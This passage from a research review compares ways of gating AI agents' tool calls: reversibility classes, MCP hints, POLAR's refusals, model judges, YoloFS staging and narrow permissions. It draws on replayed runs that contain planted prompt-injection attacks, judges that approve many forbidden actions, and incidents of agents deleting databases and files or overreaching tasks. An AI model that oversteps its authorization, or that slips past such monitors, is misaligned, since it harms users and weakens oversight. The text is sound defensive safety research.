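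Waghmare and Sufi ran 738 checks of their classifier's rules, and all passed. But they derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks show that the software follows the rules, not that the rules are right. They ran far fewer checks of real effects. For instance, they ran three simple queries on a disposable database and confirmed that the rows were unchanged.

Replay uses recorded calls, so it is safer and takes fewer resources than running new ones. Waghmare and Sufi used 2,158 recorded agent runs from two benchmarks to work out where their gate would have requested approval. But if a person had refused one of those calls, the agent might have acted differently afterwards, and a recording can't show how. Kovalenko and Redchych can run calls again because their world is simulated, though few companies could simulate all the services they use.

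Analysis and testing are most useful together. Let *O* be the effects that testers have observed. Every observed effect is possible, so *O* ⊆ *E*, and a sound analysis reports every possible effect, so *E* ⊆ *R*. If the observed and reported sets are equal, the tool's effects are known exactly. If the analysis reports a deletion that no test has produced, a reviewer knows which part of the code to read. If a test produces an effect that the analysis didn't report, such as the cancelled orders, the analysis is unsound for that tool, and the gate should stop relying on the tool's label until somebody finds the cause.

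## Whether the classification makes a sound basis for oversight

A correct description of a tool helps an overseer only if it leads to better decisions about which calls to let through. The case for building a gate on reversibility classes has four premises:

1. People or programs can classify calls reliably.
2. The class of a call matches what somebody can in fact recover.
3. A gate that uses the classes catches harmful calls without requiring too many approvals or stopping too much useful work.
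4. It does this better than MCP's hints or other methods, such as model judges, sandboxes and narrow permissions.

Even if the classes are no better than the alternatives, they may still be useful alongside them. But if people can't classify calls consistently, or the classes don't match how reversible the effects actually are, the classification is a weak basis for oversight.

### How far people agree on the classes

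Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, with a class and a written reason for each tool. They drafted it with AI assistance and still treat every entry as provisional. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, including every tool in the two rarest classes, and left two payment tools unrated for lack of evidence about how they work.

| Registry class | Tools in the registry | Tools rated in the review | Reviewer chose the same class |
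|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 333 | 34 | 28 |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 31 | 1 |
| R2, compensable | 18 | 16 | 5 |
| R3, hard to recover | 39 | 33 | 11 |
| R4, irreversible | 115 | 34 | 30 |
| Total | 536 | 148 | 75 |

The review matched the registry for 75 of 148 tools, or 51%. It gave 67 tools a higher class and 6 a lower one. The sample overstates the disagreement across the registry because it over-represents the rare middle classes. Weighting each class by its share of the registry gives a match rate of about 74%.

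Neither figure measures accuracy. Sufi co-wrote the paper. For 139 of the 148 ratings, an AI assistant proposed a class and Sufi approved the proposals in batches. Waghmare and Sufi say that this isn't independent agreement. A proper test would have several people rate the tools separately, with the same evidence and the same assumptions about what counts as an effect.

The review agreed with the registry on 58 of the 68 tools at the two ends of the scale, but on only 17 of the 80 in between. Agreement was lowest for R1, where it matters most because R1 is the only class besides "no effect" that the gate would normally let run. The review moved 30 of the 31 R1 tools to a higher class, so a gate that followed the review would ask about all 30. The reasons for these moves included whether an outsider might already have seen the change and who can reverse it.

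People seem to agree more easily on what a tool does. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had three people independently label 120 MCP tools by type of action (such as delete, send or spend), by the sensitivity of the data, and by whether the tool affects anyone else. Their agreement was 0.88 for the first label and 0.89 for the other two, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They saw only each tool's name, description and parameters, so they could have agreed on a wrong label if the description was inaccurate. The two studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results fit the earlier argument for recording effects separately from reversibility.

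Yan also had a language model assign the labels. On 100 tools that Yan hadn't used to refine the instructions, the model chose the same main action as the people for 90% and exactly the same set of actions for 69%. A rule that banned one type of action would have failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered. When Yan ran the model ten times on each of ten difficult tools, the action labels varied for five of them.

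### Comparing the classes with the hints

Waghmare and Sufi also worked out which class each tool would get from its MCP hints alone. Read-only tools become R0, and any other open-world tools become R4. The remaining tools become R3 if they are destructive and R1 if they aren't. No combination of hints gives R2, the class for compensable tools.

Of the 481 tools whose hints could be verified, the hints matched the registry's class for 363 and differed for 118. Most of the matches, 280, are easy ones because both sources treat the tool as having no effect. Among the 178 tools that the registry places in R1 or above, the hints matched for only 83, or 47%.

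The difference matters less for a gate, which only determines whether a call needs approval. For that purpose, the hints and the registry give different results for 61 tools, or 13%. A gate based on the hints would let through 20 tools that the registry would hold for approval, including ten that their authors label read-only and the registry rates as irreversible. It would also require approval for the other 41, which the registry would let through.

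These are disagreements between two sets of judgements, and Waghmare and Sufi don't claim that the registry is right in each case. The registry has one clear advantage in that its rules can take a call's arguments into account. The hints have the advantage of already existing for tens of thousands of tools, while somebody has to research and maintain every entry in the registry.

### Whether the class matches what somebody can recover

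The recovery tests described earlier found that the registry's R1 rating for Git commits is too lenient when a merge is pending, and that its R4 rating for the SQLite tool that changes rows is too strict when somebody has saved the old value. The registry is designed to rate each tool by its broadest effect, so overly strict ratings are expected, and they are safer than overly lenient ones.

Real incidents vary as much as the tests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In most cases of actual harm or a demonstrated attack, the agent had overwritten or deleted something. Among reports that recorded whether recovery was possible, 31% describe an easy recovery, 29% a laborious one, and 40% a permanent loss of some or all of the data. People are more likely to post about disasters than about files they restored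 in a minute, so the share of ordinary mistakes that cause permanent loss is probably lower than 40%.

Whether a deleted file can be restored depends largely on whether a copy exists, so "deletes a file" cannot be reliably classified on its own. R1 can be accurate when a copy is guaranteed, but only because of the backup system.

### Replaying recorded runs through a gate

To test a gate, Waghmare and Sufi counted how many calls in 2,158 recorded runs of an agent would have required approval under different rules. The runs came from AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking and travel tasks and plants hostile instructions in some of them, and from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. The agent encountered planted instructions in 949 runs. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and in 29 of those 47 the researchers could identify the call that carried it out.

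| Rule | Attack calls held for approval, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs | Successful ordinary runs without a prompt, of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity calls | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
| Ask about every write | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| Classes with session guard, web requests treated as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 | 119 |
| Classes with session guard | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |

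The classes with the session guard caught all 29 attack calls, 11 more than the simple rule about writes, and needed only nine more approvals. But the five classes contributed little to this result. All 11 additional calls involved web requests in the simulated workplace chat. The rule about writes lets such requests through as reads, whereas the session guard holds them once the agent has read data. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web requests as ordinary reads, the number caught fell back to 18. A rule about writes with the same exception for web requests would presumably have caught all 29 too.

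Without that exception, the classes remove only four prompts out of 1,895, as the third row of the table shows. Customer service accounts for 1,819 of the guard's 1,904 prompts, and there the two rules produced the same number of prompts in every run. Bookings and refunds are writes, and few of them can be restored exactly, so they still need approval under five classes instead of two. Prior-state capture could reduce the number of prompts in principle, but it removed only one from the ordinary runs and 14 from the runs with planted instructions.

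The gate would also have asked for approval on 22% of calls in ordinary runs and interrupted about 85% of the runs that had originally succeeded. By comparison, only 0.8% of the calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. The gap is partly because the gate also asks about compensable calls, and partly because customer service consists largely of changing bookings and moving money. A gate that asked only about R4 calls would need fewer approvals, but the replay didn't test one.

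The recordings all come from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 29 attack calls are too few to support a general claim about prevention. Calls that the gate catches may also still run, because it sends them to a person who can approve them.

### What people do with the prompts

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys 15 systems and finds that most request approval for single commands or calls. Claude Code users were accepting 93% of such prompts when Anthropic designed the tool's automatic approval mode, and Anthropic later reported 97%. Anthropic also found that newer users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

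A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of the calls may well be fine. In Yan's main experiment, 113 people who don't work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a pass to an airport lounge, were not fine because they went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on each action individually. For a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. People in the third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

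| Group | Average number of prompts | Excess actions approved when prompted | Excess actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| Model reviews first | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

Even the most careful group approved two-fifths of the actions that nobody had requested. If people approved attack calls at the same rate, a gate that held all 29 for approval would stop about 17. This estimate is rough because a transfer to a stranger probably looks more suspicious than a lounge pass, and nothing real was at stake in the simulation.

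In the group asked to approve every action, 12 of 34 people agreed to the permanent deletion of an old timesheet. The same number agreed to a 12-dollar travel insurance policy, and 12 also agreed to let the assistant read their bank transactions. Only seven approved a public post. The word "permanently" in the description of the deletion doesn't seem to have made people more careful.

### POLAR and the cost of refusing

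A gate that refuses calls instead of asking a person to approve them doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested such a gate in *POLAR*. A person first uses five typed relations to describe every tool that changes something. Each relation gives the tool's undo a score between 0 and 1, based on that person's confidence in the description (*w*) and the loss that remains after compensation (*l*). The account-closing examples below are illustrations.

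| Relation | Meaning | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool reverses the change | *w* | Adding and removing account credit |
| T2 | The change is reversible while a condition holds | *w* if it holds, otherwise 0 | `suspend_account`, if the account was active |
| T3 | Another tool compensates, at a loss | *w* × (1 − *l*) | `issue_refund`, if the company can cancel it for a fee |
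| T4 | The call uses something up for good | 0 | `delete_record`, without a copy |
| T5 | The call has an effect outside the system | 0 | `send_notice` |

Before a call runs, POLAR works backwards through the proposed calls and looks for an undo for each one, checking any conditions against the current data. The whole sequence gets the lowest score of any step, a numerical version of the worst-step rule for chains. POLAR refuses if it finds no complete undo or if the score is below 0.80. For example, a refund with *w* = 0.9 and a loss of 0.05 scores 0.855 and passes. With a loss of 0.2, it scores 0.72, and POLAR refuses the refund and every call proposed with it.

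Kang and colleagues tried POLAR with six models in the three customer-service domains of τ²-bench, attempting 150 runs for each combination. The table shows how much POLAR changed the average task reward, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.029 | +0.182 | +0.053 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.100 | +0.111 | +0.038 |
| Nemotron 9B | −0.033 | +0.110 | −0.053 |
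| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | −0.026 | +0.109 | 0.000 |
| gpt-oss-120B | −0.242 | −0.073 | +0.020 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.209 | −0.119 | −0.060 |

POLAR raised the reward in 8 of the 18 combinations. The retail losses are the easiest to explain, because the calls POLAR refused most often there were returns, exchanges and cancellations, which are what customers contact a shop about. With gpt-oss-120B, it refused 150 returns and 103 exchanges, and the average reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The stronger models lost more, perhaps because they made fewer mistakes, so a larger share of the refused calls would have been correct.

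The gains may have little to do with reversibility. The airline descriptions contain no T1 relations, so a version of POLAR restricted to T1 refuses nearly every change. With Qwen3-8B, this version raised the reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same tests. Weak agents presumably make many changes that the task doesn't call for, and any rule that stops those changes will help. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show a benefit beyond cautious refusal, and that task reward doesn't measure prevented harm.

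An irreversible call can be exactly what the customer wants. A gate based only on the class can't distinguish a return the customer asked for from one the agent invented. The class should therefore determine when the gate checks authorization, not whether the call is authorized. POLAR has a mode that asks the user for consent, but the surviving records don't allow a fair comparison with it.

### Model judges

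Model judges are designed to check authorization. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed call, then decides whether the user has authorized the call. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. If the judge blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and tries something safer, so a false alarm usually leads to a retry rather than an interruption.

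At its best, a judge is far less intrusive than the gate in the replay. Anthropic found that its judge blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls among 10,000 real calls by its own staff. Cursor, another maker of coding agents, reports that its judge blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted. A judge also needs no registry and can consider arguments and context that nobody anticipated. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default on every plan.

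The judge lets through actions it should block more often than it blocks actions it should allow. Anthropic's version let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the judge had correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2026) tested the judges of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks with deliberately incomplete requests. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old test files for a range of tickets without saying whose files it may delete. The judges approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the forbidden actions, and blocked between 10% and 37% of the permitted ones. Stronger models didn't consistently do better, because the rules against 132 of the 143 forbidden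 actions appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so no judge could have known them.

Auto mode already relies on a rough classification by reversibility. Tools that can't modify anything run without a check by the judge, and so do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review those through version control. This keeps the judge fast but leaves some actions unchecked. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites an outside test in which 36.8% of actions fell outside the judge's scope. The exemption for project files may account for many of them, and it is justified only if the files are under version control.

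### Staging and snapshots

For files on the user's own machine, software can avoid predicting effects by recording them. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system for Linux that works as follows:

1. The agent runs a command, and YoloFS puts all the resulting changes in a staging area, where the agent sees them as though they were real.
2. YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
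3. If the agent finds something wrong, it returns to an earlier snapshot and tries again.
4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits or discards them.

Reversibility determines the design of YoloFS here too. Changes to files can wait for review, but reading a file can't be undone, so YoloFS asks before the agent opens files outside the project, such as the user's login keys.

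Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, the agent went ahead in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it took the changes for normal behaviour, but they stayed in the staging area, where the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS reduced the average number of prompts per task from 0.9 to 0.4, and the agent succeeded about as often as without it.

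This is the best result for any method within its range. YoloFS needs no labels for file changes, so classification mistakes can't affect how it handles them. Cordon, one of the agent runtimes described earlier, achieves something similar. But YoloFS covers only local files, and no staging area can hold a payment that another company's server has already made. The tests also used a script in place of the user, so they don't show whether a real person would have spotted the damage in the last three tasks.

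### Narrow permissions

Permissions limit what an agent can do, whatever it attempts. In the PocketOS incident, the agent could not have deleted the database if its token had really been limited to managing domain names. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) develops permissions for a single task, which can depend on details such as the amount and recipient of a transfer.

The strongest evidence for this approach comes from Yang and colleagues. They added a sentence to each request that stated its limits, for example that the agent may delete only the user's test files for one named component. On the same recorded actions, the judges' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the judges also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated all the tasks with these sentences, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for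 Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

However, the researchers derived the sentences from the answer key, so every limit was complete and correct. Ordinary users would have to write their own limits, and Yan's experiment suggests that they avoid deciding in advance. The 35 people who set standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked all the unwanted actions and no necessary ones, 23 of the 35 chose "ask". Of the 148 excess actions that ran in this group, 133 ran because the user approved them at the prompt.

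Permissions also don't limit the damage an agent can do within them. An agent that has to delete customer records needs permission to delete them, and it can then delete the wrong one.

So the evidence doesn't support replacing these methods with a gate built on classes, but the classes could be used to choose which method handles each call. In the account closure example, the suspension and the deletion change the company's own database, so the company can save the earlier state and let the agent proceed. It can't take back the notice, and it may not be able to take back the refund, so those two calls need a check against the customer's request before they run. That check is easier when the agent's permissions are narrower. Two or three classes are probably enough for this purpose, so it doesn't depend on the finer distinctions, on which the review found little agreement.

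### Does a "reversible" label invite carelessness?

If people and programs treat a call as reversible, they may check less carefully whether the agent should make it. The company then accumulates small mistakes that are reversible in theory but that nobody reverses.

Yang and colleagues found this behaviour in Codex's model judge, which rates both how well the user has authorized an action and how risky the action is. In one test with the limits fully stated, it rated 76 of 84 forbidden actions as poorly authorized. Of these, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 cases, its reasons included the action being reversible, limited or small.

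It is less clear whether people react in the same way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners consider reversibility when they grant permissions, and it recommends that permission prompts show whether an action is recoverable. None of these studies showed people the same action with and without a "reversible" label, which would test the objection directly.

The usual reply is that approving 93% or 97% of all prompts is hardly careful either, and that removing needless prompts would leave people more attention for the important ones. Yan's experiment does not support the idea that fewer prompts make people more careful. People with standing rules saw fewer prompts than those asked to approve every action, yet they approved a larger share of the excess actions. This may be partly because they saw only the prompts that their own rules sent back to them.

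A better reply compares the harm that a prompt prevents with the harm that a later review removes. Let *d* be the chance that a person refuses a mistaken call when prompted. Let *q* be the chance that somebody notices the mistake in time if the call runs unattended, and *r* the share of the harm that undoing it removes. On average, a prompt prevents a fraction *d* of the harm, and a later review removes *q* × *r*. Suppose *d* is 0.6, as in Yan's most careful group, and *r* is 0.9. If reviewers notice 80% of mistakes in time, later review removes 72% of the harm, compared with 60% for a prompt. If they relax because of the label and notice only 40%, it removes 36%.

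The objection is therefore about *q*, which an overseer can measure by deliberately making a few harmless mistakes and counting how many the reviewers find. There is some evidence that people keep watching. As users of Claude Code gain experience, they approve more actions automatically, but they also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work. But the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or corrections, so the figures don't measure how many harmful actions these users would catch.

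The behaviour of the Codex judge suggests that any gate may use reversibility to decide whether review happens before or after a call, but should never let it make up for missing authorization. The wording of the label probably matters too. Unlike "reversible", "an administrator can restore this record until Friday" gives the reviewer a deadline and a person to call.
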